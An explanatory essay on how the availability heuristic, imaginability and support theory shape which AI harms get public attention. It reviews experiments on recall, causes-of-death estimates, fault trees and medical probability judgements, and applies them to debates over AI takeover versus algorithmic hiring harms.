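# Why public debate about AI risk gravitates to salient threats, and how availability shapes which harms get attention

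## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Public discussion of artificial intelligence (AI) gives unequal attention to its possible harms, which include lost jobs, biased decisions, fraud, surveillance, new weapons and the end of humanity. One common explanation from psychology is the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how frequent or likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. Applied to AI, the claim is that harms resembling a well-known film, a past disaster or a recent news story get more attention than harms that resemble nothing familiar, whatever their actual size.

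The standard example of an easily pictured harm comes from the film *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991). A computer system called Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. one day in August 1997, then launches nuclear weapons at Russia. The story has a villain, a date and an explosion, and many people who never saw the film could retell it. Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, argue that Skynet's "charisma" interferes with rational assessment of the danger.

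A harm from hiring software provides a comparison. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for 156 employers by scoring how they played a set of online games. The software declined to recommend roughly 42% of the approximately 4.2 million applications in the records, and an applicant without a recommendation was unlikely to reach a human reader. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation for any of them, a higher rate than chance would produce. In a simulation, applicants had to send 25 applications to bring the rate of total rejection below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

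Hardly anyone can see this happen. The applicant sees ten refusals, each with an ordinary explanation, and each employer sees one candidate it did not pick. Researchers who study a single employer miss the pattern too, because they cannot follow an applicant from firm to firm. But when the harm is told as one person's story, it is about as easy to grasp as a film plot. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), for example, includes the case of a man who learned that every firm he had applied to used the same algorithm, which had apparently detected his mental health condition and lowered his score because of it.

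### Terms

In *Availability* (1973), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman proposed that when people find it hard to judge how frequent or probable something is, they rely instead on how easily examples come to mind. This usually works because common things are generally easier to recall than rare ones. It misleads when something other than frequency affects how easily examples come to mind. For example, a driver who passes an overturned car feels for a while that accidents are more likely, although seeing one accident adds little evidence about how likely they are.

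Salience is how strongly something stands out, whatever its true size or likelihood, and it is one reason things are easy to recall. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, suggested that watching a house burn probably affects a person's estimate of how likely such fires are more than reading about one in the local paper does.

Imaginability is how easily a person can picture an event they have never seen. It matters a lot for AI because many of the disputed harms have not happened. When past experience seems irrelevant, people imagine scenarios and judge how probable each one is by how easy it was to imagine. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, vivid descriptions of everything that could go wrong on an expedition make it look extremely dangerous, but people may badly underestimate the risk if some of the dangers never occur to them.

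Here, a harm is a bad outcome for someone, and a risk is a possible harm together with its probability and severity. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition of risk, adapted from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The blanket rejections in the pymetrics records are a harm that has occurred. A takeover by something like Skynet is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Attention is the time, space or effort that people give to a harm, and concern is how worried they say they are about it.

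Availability is a way of arriving at an estimate, though it is easily confused with fear, which is a feeling. The two interact because people recall emotionally charged events more easily, as Roy-Stang and Davies (2025) note in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*. But something can come readily to mind without frightening anybody. Li and colleagues surveyed 960 people in the United States about scenarios in which a chatbot fails. Respondents widely recognised faults that appear in the output, such as invented facts, but often missed faults earlier in the process, such as the way developers had collected the data. An invented citation is memorable because the user encounters it directly. Wishes and incentives don't account for the classic errors either, since Tversky and Kahneman found several of them even when they paid people for correct answers.

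Media bias is also a separate matter, because editors select stories before any reader recalls them. If newspapers covered only one type of accident, a reader who counted every report correctly would still reach a wrong total because the sample was skewed.

Availability is hardest to separate from a considered judgement that a danger is large. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how public figures discuss risk, sets out a basic rule of risk management that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. For example, a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that kills a million people has the same expected death toll as an accident that is certain to kill 100. Someone who reasons this way may give a lot of attention to an event they think unlikely, whether or not it comes easily to mind.

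Agar and Vilaça call a change in worry "intrinsic" when new evidence causes it and "extrinsic" when something else does, such as a new film with good actors. This distinction is hard to apply to real people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk that was followed by a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of the probability of existential risk, if advanced AI develops unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Estimates moved less among people who already knew the subject, and larger rises tended to go with larger gains in confidence, a pattern that the paper interprets as people updating their beliefs. That may be right, but a gripping story could produce the same pattern, since newcomers start with fewer images of the danger as well as fewer arguments. To separate the effect of the evidence from that of a vivid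 presentation, the organisers would have needed a second audience that heard the same evidence delivered without drama.

### Four statements inside the claim

In ordinary use the claim runs four statements together:

1. People judge a harm to be likelier when examples of it come to mind easily.
2. Public attention goes to the harms that come to mind easily.
3. Other harms lose attention as a result.
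4. The resulting distribution of attention is a mistake.

Psychologists can test whether people judge an event more likely when examples of it come to mind easily. They do this by changing what people recall. But public attention also depends on editors, officials and funders, who have reasons of their own. A newspaper may run a story about killer robots because it sells, even if nobody on the staff thinks killer robots are likely. So the psychological claim could be true of individuals and still explain little about news coverage.

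Displacement occurs when attention to one harm reduces attention to, or concern about, another. The psychologist Elke Weber described people as having a "finite pool of worry". Agar and Vilaça conclude from this that too much worry about Skynet risks leaving too little for climate change, though they allow that the collective pool could grow. For AI harms, it could grow considerably. A film about a machine takeover might interest viewers in AI generally, and some of them might then read about hiring software. Attention would then be unequal, but no harm would have lost any.

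Calling the outcome a mistake requires an independent standard for how much attention a harm should get. Agar and Vilaça suspect that superintelligent AI gets more worry than it warrants, but they say they offer no analysis of how much it does warrant, so their suspicion remains a conjecture. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) makes a more explicit comparison. It compares the contents of federal documents with the ratings of 272 experts, who judged how vulnerable each sector of the economy is to each of 24 AI risks. Finance and healthcare, which the experts rated as highly vulnerable, got less coverage than public administration or national security. Hung and colleagues treat the result only as a rough ranking of sectors. Expert scores and percentages of documents are different kinds of quantity, so subtracting one from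 the other does not give the size of a gap.

### Four measures of attention

Researchers measure attention in at least four ways. They ask people how worried they are, count news coverage, measure the space that harms take up in policy texts, and track money and staff. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), for example, uses news coverage to examine the negative impacts of AI that news media prioritise.

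Each of these involves choices that can change the answer. For example, Hung and colleagues covered 684 federal documents and measured both breadth, the share of documents that mention a risk, and depth, the share of those that treat it in detail. For nearly every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it treated it in detail, so a risk can look prominent by breadth but neglected by depth. The collection also mixes enacted and proposed measures and leaves out most general laws. That omission matters for harms like hiring discrimination, because US employment law applies whether or not a computer did the screening.

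Figures on money and staff are closer to what institutions do, but they rarely correspond to particular harms. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* classifies every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019. The share devoted to AI safety rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, a large increase in research effort as far as papers track it. The total alone does not show which harms the extra work addresses, and it excludes spending by regulators, courts and charities.

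The measures can give different results because they record the decisions of different people working under different limits. A survey respondent can be very worried about every item on a list, but a front page has a fixed size and a budget has a fixed total. News coverage can change within a week, while legislation takes months or years, and a research group that has hired specialists in one problem will not drop it when news coverage shifts. Job loss is an example. Neuroscience News reports a study of more than 10,000 people who were more concerned about job loss, bias and disinformation than about future threats to humanity. Yet most socioeconomic risks get comparatively little space in the federal documents that Hung and colleagues examined. Depending on the measure chosen, someone could argue that the economic effects of AI get plenty of attention or hardly any.

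### A charge made in both directions

People who stress extinction often hear that they have watched too many films. Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who divided the AI safety community into those with addressable concerns about biased content and "people who saw Terminator too many times". Drezner's own explanation is kinder. History offers few real examples of a technology that threatens everyone, so experts and ordinary citizens alike turn to fiction. (Some critics of extinction talk make no appeal to availability at all: Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* puts present harms first because it rates extinction by a rogue AI as extremely unlikely.)

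People who worry about extinction also use the availability heuristic to explain why others dismiss the risk. PauseAI's *Psychology of x-risk*, from a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, argues that people dismiss extinction because nobody can see it before it is too late, while they can remember many doomsday prophets who turned out to be wrong. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, had already made a similar argument using floods. People on flood plains refuse insurance even at heavily subsidised prices, and one explanation is that they cannot conceive of a flood worse than those they have lived through. On this view, people who concentrate on biased software and disinformation are preparing only for the kinds of harm they have already seen.

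Roy-Stang and Davies accept both possibilities, which are compatible because they rest on different kinds of availability. Films have made a machine takeover easy to imagine, though no one can remember one happening. Many people have encountered biased or false output from a chatbot, or at least read about it. The heuristic alone does not determine whether a vivid fiction or a dull memory will influence a given person more, so it can explain high and low worry about extinction equally well. A fair test has to establish which examples come to people's minds separately from how worried they are, and apply the same standard to both camps.

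### Kinds of evidence

Laboratory experiments can show that changing what people recall or imagine changes how they judge a risk, though usually in individuals, over minutes, and on questions far simpler than the future of AI. Theories of public attention describe how such a small effect might grow across a society, but they are weak evidence without case histories or data. Surveys record what people say they fear but not why, and a questionnaire that lists ten dangers has just brought those ten to mind. Counts of news stories and policy documents measure how much space a topic got, not what readers took from it or whether editors or officials chose it for its vividness. The films and past disasters that people cite show which comparisons came to mind, though a speaker may have picked the comparison after reaching the conclusion. Experiments that expose people to one risk and then ask about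 another directly test whether one concern displaces another in what people say, but a null result would not rule out competition for a ministry's budget. Even together, this evidence could not settle whether unequal attention is a mistake without some estimate of how likely and how severe the harms are, and of how much good the extra attention would do.

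## Laboratory experiments on recall, imagination and judged risk

Experiments bear most directly on the psychological part of the claim, that people judge a harm to be more likely when examples of it come to mind easily. Tversky and Kahneman based a possible explanation on the long-known fact that people associate two things more strongly the more often they occur together. Someone who needs to estimate how often something happens can therefore judge by how easily they recall examples. To estimate how common divorce is in their town, they try to think of divorced acquaintances, and the more easily they can do so, the more common they judge divorce to be.

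People can judge quickly and fairly accurately how many examples of something they could recall, without first recalling them all. In one study, 28 people had seven seconds to estimate how many examples of a category, such as flowers or Russian novelists, they could name in two minutes. Across 16 categories, the estimates had a correlation of 0.93 (1 is perfect) with the number of examples people actually produced.

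People make a mistake when they treat how easily examples come to mind as a measure of frequency alone, because fame and the way memory is organised also affect recall.

### Letters and famous names

People can think of words that begin with K more easily than words with K in third place. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five letters (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 of the 152 people chose first place for most of the letters. The median estimate for each letter was that it appeared in first place twice as often as in third.

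The letter-position experiment is probably the best-known demonstration of the availability heuristic, but it is one of the weaker ones. In the word count that Tversky and Kahneman used, only eight consonants are more common as the third letter of a word than as the first, and they took all five of their test letters from those eight. A participant who knew that most consonants are more common at the start of a word, and applied that rule to every letter, would have got all five wrong without recalling any examples.

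In 1998 the psychologists Peter Sedlmeier, Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer tested the explanation in German with a wider selection of letters. They pointed out that "ease" could mean the number of words a person retrieves or the speed at which words come to mind, but neither version predicted people's judgements well. The judgements rose and fell with the true frequencies, but people overestimated low frequencies and underestimated high ones.

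Tversky and Kahneman played listeners recordings of 39 names. Some heard 19 very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, mixed with 20 less famous men, and others heard the reverse. Asked whether their list had contained more men or more women, 80 of 99 listeners wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Other listeners, who tried to write down the names, recalled an average of 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others. The experimenters varied how memorable the names were while keeping the numbers of men and women almost equal, so fame is the likely cause of the error.

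### The feeling of ease and the number of examples

In the famous-names experiment, listeners may have counted the names they could recall, or they may have relied on how easy recall felt. These explanations are hard to tell apart because people usually recall more when recall feels easier.

Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991), in *Ease of retrieval as information*, tested whether people judge by how many examples they recall or by how easily they recall them. They asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions when they had behaved assertively, and then to rate their own assertiveness. Recalling twelve is harder, so people should rate themselves higher after twelve if they go by number, but higher after six if they go by ease. Those who recalled twelve examples gave themselves the lower ratings. Among people who had to find twelve examples, those recalling unassertive behaviour even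 rated themselves as more assertive than those recalling assertive behaviour.

The effect depended on what people thought the difficulty meant. Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) describe a version in which people could attribute the difficulty to distracting music. They relied instead on the number of examples, rating themselves as more assertive after recalling twelve than after six. *The availability heuristic revisited* (1995) reports a similar result for frequency estimates in an experiment with 28 students. The students gave the lowest estimates when they believed something irrelevant had helped them recall examples, and the highest when they believed it had hindered them.

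Attempts to repeat the assertiveness study have gone less well. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) combined published and unpublished experiments on ease of retrieval and found a moderate effect, of about 0.4 standard deviations, after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. But *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (Replication Index, 2021) reports that a project repeated 12 experiments in a large, nationally representative sample and succeeded with all of them except the assertiveness study. Another attempt, with 661 participants, also found no effect on assertiveness ratings. The large failed replications deserve more weight than a combination of many small studies, because correcting for missing results requires guessing which results are missing.

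This doesn't affect the famous-names finding, which doesn't depend on whether people used a feeling or a count. It does weaken the prediction that asking people to list a dozen ways AI could go wrong would tend to reassure them, because most would run out of ideas. That prediction assumes the feeling of difficulty has a strong influence, and the evidence for this is too shaky to rely on.

### Judging causes of death

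In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues studied real dangers instead of word lists. They chose 41 causes of death for which the United States kept yearly statistics and arranged them in 106 pairs. For each pair, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, judged which cause killed more people and by what factor.

Both groups could usually pick the deadlier of two causes of death if it killed at least twice as many people as the other, but they made some large errors. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, yet only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose strokes. On average, the students estimated that accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes. They also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many.

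Lichtenstein and colleagues separated two patterns in these errors. First, people overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones, whatever the causes were. This pattern may not involve availability, because people who are unsure of a number tend to avoid extreme guesses. Second, people gave higher estimates for some causes than for others with similar death tolls. When another 74 students estimated yearly deaths directly, they gave relatively high figures for floods, tornadoes, car accidents and cancer, and relatively low ones for diabetes, asthma and heart disease. Drama seems to explain this second pattern, except that the students underestimated deaths from lightning, which is at least as dramatic as a car accident.

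To see whether the news could explain the second pattern, the researchers counted the deaths that a local Oregon newspaper reported on 184 days. The paper reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides, although suicides were more common, and it reported no deaths from diabetes or breast cancer. Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic extended the comparison in 1979 to two newspapers on opposite coasts. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but the two papers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases.

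The number of deaths that the newspapers reported correlated at about 0.70 with people's estimates. Both could have reflected the true death tolls, so Combs and Slovic held those constant statistically, and the correlations rose to 0.89 for one newspaper and 0.85 for the other. But Slovic and colleagues warned that the correlations don't show whether newspapers shape what people think is dangerous or editors print what readers already care about.

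The news is still skewed in the same direction. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares deaths from 15 causes in the United States in 2023 with coverage of those causes in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of those deaths but got 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism got more than half of the coverage.

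Lichtenstein and colleagues also tried to correct the errors by explaining them. They showed people pairs of causes of death that earlier students had badly misjudged, along with the students' answers, and asked for better ones. One group also read that vivid, memorable or heavily reported causes tend to seem more common than they are. On average, 53.8% of that group's answers were closer to the truth than the earlier ones, compared with 52.4% for people who had read no explanation. Knowing about the bias barely helped, perhaps because people still didn't know how large the error was in a particular case.

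### Do people believe the news or their own circle?

Textbooks cited the causes-of-death study for decades as proof that distorted news distorts people's sense of danger, but the original researchers had never tested statistically whether people misjudged dramatic causes differently from undramatic ones. Pachur (2024) ran that test in *The perception of dramatic risks*, classifying 22 of the 41 causes as dramatic and 17 as undramatic, and leaving two unclassified. He then ranked the causes by actual deaths, by media coverage and by people's estimates of deaths. If people overestimate dramatic dangers, those dangers should rank higher by estimated deaths than by actual deaths.

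Only three data sets included both estimates and media coverage: the original American one, a German one that Hertwig, Pachur and Stephanie Kurzenhäuser published in 2005, and a Swiss one that Pachur, Hertwig and Florian Steinmann published in 2012. In all three, the media gave dramatic causes more prominence than their death tolls justified, but people overestimated those causes only in the American data. The combined results were about seven times more likely if people misjudged dramatic and undramatic causes to the same degree than if they misjudged them differently.

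This seriously challenges the textbook account but does not refute it. When Pachur added eight more sets of estimates, for which nobody had measured media coverage, the evidence became inconclusive. One of his analyses then showed a small tendency to overestimate the causes that people had rated as more dramatic. Rankings can also hide errors. If someone thinks homicide kills five times as many people as it does, a ranking shows the error only if it moves homicide above another cause.

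The number of cases people knew of among their family, friends and acquaintances predicted their estimates much better in all three countries. Media coverage helped to predict estimates in the American data, but not in the German or Swiss data. Relying on one's own circle is also sensible, since in each country the causes of death that people knew of from their circles matched the national statistics more closely than media coverage did.

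These results fit the availability heuristic in its general form. People apparently judged frequency by the examples they could recall, but gave less weight to examples from newspapers and films. If that is right, a person can remember a film about a killer robot in detail and still discount it when estimating how often robots kill.

A rival explanation is the affect heuristic, in which people judge how risky something is by whether they feel good or bad about it, without necessarily recalling any examples. In an experiment that Melissa Finucane and colleagues published in 2000, people who read that a technology such as nuclear power had large benefits then rated its risks as lower, although they had learned nothing new about the risks. A general liking for the technology would explain this result, but it is hard to see how recalling accidents would.

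Feeling and recall are hard to separate because events such as plane crashes are both frightening and memorable. The German study tested both kinds of explanation, and recall of cases from people's own circles was among the best predictors of which danger they thought killed more people. The Swiss researchers compared the availability and affect heuristics directly, using several kinds of question. Recall of cases from people's own circles again best predicted their answers overall, while examples from the media had little influence. Feelings mattered more when participants rated how risky something was, or how much money preventing a death was worth, than when they estimated the number of deaths.

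The wording of a question about AI may therefore determine whether a researcher measures recall or feeling. People may search their memory for cases when asked how often chatbots give false medical advice, but consult a feeling when asked how worried they are about AI.

### Imagining events that have never happened

All of this concerns events that have happened many times. People have to judge an unprecedented event by the stories they can imagine, and Tversky and Kahneman expected those stories to be too simple. People would change one or two obvious things and keep everything else as it is, and once they had a convincing story, they would find it hard to think of others. In 1973 no experiments supported these conjectures.

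Kahneman and Tversky later called this way of judging the simulation heuristic. People who use it judge how likely something is, or how nearly it happened, by how easily they can imagine it happening. In one of their examples, two men stuck in the same traffic jam reach the airport half an hour after their flights were due to leave. One man's flight left on time, but the other's was delayed and left five minutes before he arrived. Both men had expected to miss their flights, but most people expect the second man to be more upset because it is easier to imagine him catching his. The example concerns regret, so it doesn't show that ease of imagining changes estimates of probability.

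In experiments published in 1978, John Carroll tested whether imagining an event makes it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, he asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then gave the candidate it had imagined winning a better chance than the other group did. Carroll found a similar effect when people imagined how a college football team's season would go. Because he assigned the outcomes at random, the exercise itself must have changed the estimates. Still, people may have taken the instruction as a hint, or used the time to think of reasons why that candidate might win.

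A 1985 experiment by Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues better isolated ease of imagining. They told students about a disease they had invented, called Hyposcenia-B. Some students read that it caused headaches, muscle aches and low energy, which almost anyone can picture. Others read that it caused a vague sense of disorientation, a malfunctioning nervous system and an inflamed liver. Some students only read the description, while others also tried to imagine having the disease.

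Students who imagined the familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease than students who had only read about them. When the symptoms were obscure, trying to imagine the disease made it seem less likely. If the students had only been responding to a hint from the experimenter, their estimates should have risen in both cases. They seem to have treated the difficulty of imagining an inflamed liver as evidence that they would not get the disease. Schwarz and colleagues proposed the same kind of inference for assertiveness, and the failed replications of that work are a reason for caution here.

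Imagining can also affect what people do. In a 1982 field experiment, Larry Gregory, Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter visited homeowners in Arizona. About 47% of those who imagined themselves enjoying cable television later subscribed, compared with about 20% of those who only heard about its advantages. Picturing something pleasant may have made it more attractive without making it seem more likely, so the experiment is stronger evidence about persuasion than about judged risk.

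### From the laboratory to AI

The people in the causes-of-death studies could check their memories of the news against what had happened to people they knew. Someone wondering how common it is to lose a job to AI, or to fall for a cloned-voice scam, can likewise think through their friends and relatives. This works badly for harms from hiring software, because a friend who has had ten job rejections usually doesn't know that the same program produced them.

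Recalling cases from their own circle can't help people judge the risk of human extinction. No one's circle contains any cases, and none would until the day of the disaster, whether the danger was large or small. Some people may find this reassuring, while others may rely on films that they would ignore if they had better evidence. The studies of familiar dangers don't show which response is more common, because their participants could nearly always recall real cases.

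Sherman's disease experiment is a closer parallel. A machine that launches missiles is easy for most people to picture, like the headache. A gradual loss of human control over the economy, with no single moment of disaster, is hard to picture, like the inflamed liver. If the finding applies here, urging people to imagine the gradual version could leave them less convinced of the risk. Describing it through particular people and events would be safer. The prediction is easy to test, but it may not hold, because a change in a whole society is much larger to picture than an imaginary illness that a student might catch.

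The effect of films on judged risk is less certain than people often assume. Tversky and Kahneman thought that many readers must have felt that an accidental nuclear war was more likely after seeing a film about one. When Lennart Sjöberg and Elisabeth Engelberg tested the idea in 2010 with films about dramatic risks, some viewers became more worried and others less, and the changes had faded ten days later. Seeing *Terminator 2* once in 1991 is therefore unlikely to explain what someone thinks about AI today. Decades of similar stories, jokes and headlines might have a lasting effect, but an hour-long experiment cannot reproduce that exposure.

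In the 1970s, scientists working on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, publicly warned of a remote possibility that a new organism could escape and cause harm. Slovic and colleagues quote an account in which the public first praised the scientists for acting responsibly, but speculation then grew, the most frightening scenarios got the widest publicity, and many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. Slovic and colleagues attribute this to availability, because discussing an unlikely danger makes it easier to imagine. But people who become worried when a field's leading scientists say they are worried may simply be trusting experts.

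Experiments on AI would also lack known answers to check people's estimates against. Lichtenstein and colleagues could show that their students were wrong about strokes because the government had counted the deaths, but nobody can look up the probability that AI will cause human extinction. If a researcher asked a randomly chosen half of a group to imagine a machine takeover, and that half gave higher estimates than the rest, this would show that imagining had influenced them, but not whether it had made their estimates more accurate.

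## Experiments on what a list of dangers leaves out

People who judge an unfamiliar risk often work from a list someone else made. Engineers make such lists as fault trees, diagrams that start from a failure and branch into its possible causes. Slovic and colleagues reproduce one for radioactive waste buried in a salt mine. The causes of a leak in that tree include a volcano, a large meteorite, accidental drilling and a badly sealed shaft. Fault trees matter most for new technologies, because there are few past accidents to count.

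Nothing on the diagram shows that the engineers forgot a cause. Readers have to think of it unprompted, while the listed causes come to mind easily. Specialists miss causes too. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables ran too close together. Anyone who considered each system separately could have missed that danger.

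### The car that would not start

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978, reprinted 2012) measured how far people allow for what a diagram omits. The full diagram showed why a car might not start. It had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Smaller branches gave details, such as lights left on under "battery". Participants imagined 100 trips delayed by at least a minute because a car failed to start, and estimated how many of those delays each branch caused.

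Ninety-three students saw the full tree, 29 saw one without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. Everyone's instructions included a warning that the named categories probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

Students with the full tree attributed 7.8% of the delays to "all other problems" and 39% to starting, ignition and mischief together. Students who couldn't see those three branches should therefore have put about 46.8% under "other", but they put only 14%. Most of the difference went to the branches they could see. The battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%.

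The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average.

| Who judged | Branches removed | "Other" with the full tree | What "other" should have become | What it became |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

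Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, but the mechanics may have done slightly better than that suggests. They moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", compared with 16% for students who saw the same pruned tree, though they still failed to account for more than half of what was missing. Only 29 mechanics took part, 13 with the full tree and 16 with the pruned one, so the difference between mechanics and students could be chance.

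"Should have" here means consistent with the group that saw the full tree, whose own estimates may have been wrong about how cars fail. The experiment shows that the diagram changed people's answers, but not that the longer diagram made them accurate.

In a second study, people who saw pruned trees also judged starting failures of all kinds less likely. So leaving causes off a list can lower people's estimate of the whole danger, as well as change how much of it they attribute to each cause.

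### Forgetting, inattention and other explanations

Availability offers a simple explanation, which is that students didn't think of the ignition system because they didn't see it on the page. But several other things could produce the same figures. Participants may have assumed that a diagram of "major deficiencies" would include the biggest ones. They may have counted a wiring fault under "battery" because no better heading was left. Or they may have been unsure of the answer and started by giving each heading a roughly equal share, which would keep the share for "other" low no matter how many causes it covered. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two branches, which fits the equal-shares and availability explanations equally well.

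Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, partly distinguished forgetting from inattention. They asked 59 hospital doctors at Stanford about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half the doctors estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

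Doctors who saw the short list gave "none of the above" a probability of 50%. Those who saw the long list gave the same possibilities a total of 69%, and their estimate for gastroenteritis was 16%, compared with 31% on the short list. The longer list may have reminded some doctors of diseases they had overlooked, or made them pay more attention to diseases they already had in mind.

The researchers described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each to estimate the probability of only one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer than that. Exactly one of these had to happen, so the averages should have added up to 100%, but they came to 164%. Forgetting can't easily explain this, since physicians know that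 a patient may live or die. They apparently gave too much weight to the outcome they were asked about and too little to the others. All four estimates were also higher than the frequencies in the medical literature.

The physicians knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes, so they were less likely to take the question itself as a hint that the outcome was likely. Redelmeier and colleagues also gave the case to 149 medical students, asking half for the probability that the man would survive his hospital stay and half for the probability that he would die during it. The average answers were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. If asking about an outcome raised its estimate, the total should have been above 100%. The students had only two outcomes to consider, so a question about one made the other obvious.

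### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can therefore get different probabilities. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence a person finds for it. That evidence may be statistics, or only the ease with which examples come to mind. If exactly one of two descriptions, A and B, must be true, the judged probability of A is its share of their combined support:

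P(A,B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The theory also has a rule that replacing a general category with the specific possibilities inside it, called unpacking, tends to raise the category's total support. "Homicide" should get no more support than "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger", which should get no more than the sum of the two kinds judged separately. Redelmeier and colleagues compare this to a coastline, whose measured length grows as the map becomes more detailed. Under the formula, unpacking A makes A seem more likely, while unpacking B makes A seem less likely.

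Causes of death were one of the first subjects psychologists applied the theory to. Tversky and Koehler found that listing types of natural death made such deaths seem more likely (recounted in Karmarkar and Kupor, *The Unlikelihood Effect*, 2022).

*The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* (Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, 1997) examines how much support possibilities lose when they are not named. Suppose a student must be majoring in one of four subjects, and the evidence for each is equally strong. Someone judging the probability of economics weighs it against "not economics", which covers the other three. If lumping those three together halves their support, from 3 to 1.5, economics gets 1 / (1 + 1.5), or 40%. Each of the other subjects also gets 40% when judged the same way, so the four judgements total 160%.

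In the first experiment, 115 people were told one course a student had taken and estimated the probability that the student was majoring in each of four subjects: economics, political science, psychology and sociology. For all but seven people, the four estimates added up to more than 100%. The totals were higher when the course was statistics or Western civilisation, which seemed related to all four majors, than when it was physics or French literature. Evidence that suited every major raised all four estimates, although raising one should have meant lowering another.

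### An example with invented figures

Suppose a survey asks which kind of harm from AI will hurt people the most over the next ten years, so only one answer can be right. Using invented numbers, say a respondent finds 40 units of support for job loss, 20 for autonomous weapons and 20 for "other AI harms". A second version of the survey splits "other AI harms" into fraud, biased hiring software, surveillance and anything else. The respondent finds 12, 10, 10 and 8 units of support for these, or 40 in all.

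| Harm (invented figures) | Judged probability with "other" as one item | Judged probability with "other" as four items |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 40/80 = 50% | 40/100 = 40% |
| Autonomous weapons | 20/80 = 25% | 20/100 = 20% |
| Other AI harms, in total | 20/80 = 25% | 40/100 = 40% |

The respondent has learned nothing about AI between the two versions, but the other harms together now seem as likely as job loss to do the most damage.

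People who see only the short list will probably give too little weight to the harms it doesn't name. A long list can push the total too high, because each new item attracts some support of its own. We can't determine from support theory whether 25% or 40% is closer to the truth. In the case of the heart-attack patient, a comparison with published frequencies showed that naming an outcome led physicians to overestimate it.

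Either side of the argument about AI could benefit from this, knowingly or not. A campaigner who describes twelve routes to extinction may make it seem more likely than one who only says "extinction". Dividing "bias" into twelve kinds of unfair decision may do the same for bias. To compare the two dangers fairly, a list has to break both down in similar detail.

Real AI harms can also happen together, unlike the outcomes in these experiments, so the separate probabilities of a large fraud and of mass job losses can correctly add up to more than 100%. A total above 100% is evidence of inflated estimates only when the outcomes exclude one another.

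Longer lists can affect decisions too. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 148 medical students a description of a woman with a fever, a headache and a long history of lupus. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% when it also mentioned four other possibilities. Both versions gave the same facts about the patient, and a competent doctor could have thought of the missing diagnoses.

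### Attempts to reduce the effect

Warning people that the list is incomplete is evidently not enough, since the students in the car experiment were warned. Fischhoff and colleagues also varied the amount of detail in the whole tree or in some of its branches, with only small effects.

Asking people for frequencies instead of probabilities may help a little. Tversky and Koehler found that the combined estimates for the parts of a category exceeded the estimate for the whole by less when people judged frequencies than when they judged probabilities. But the car experiment asked how many delays out of 100 each branch caused, and the omissions still distorted the answers.

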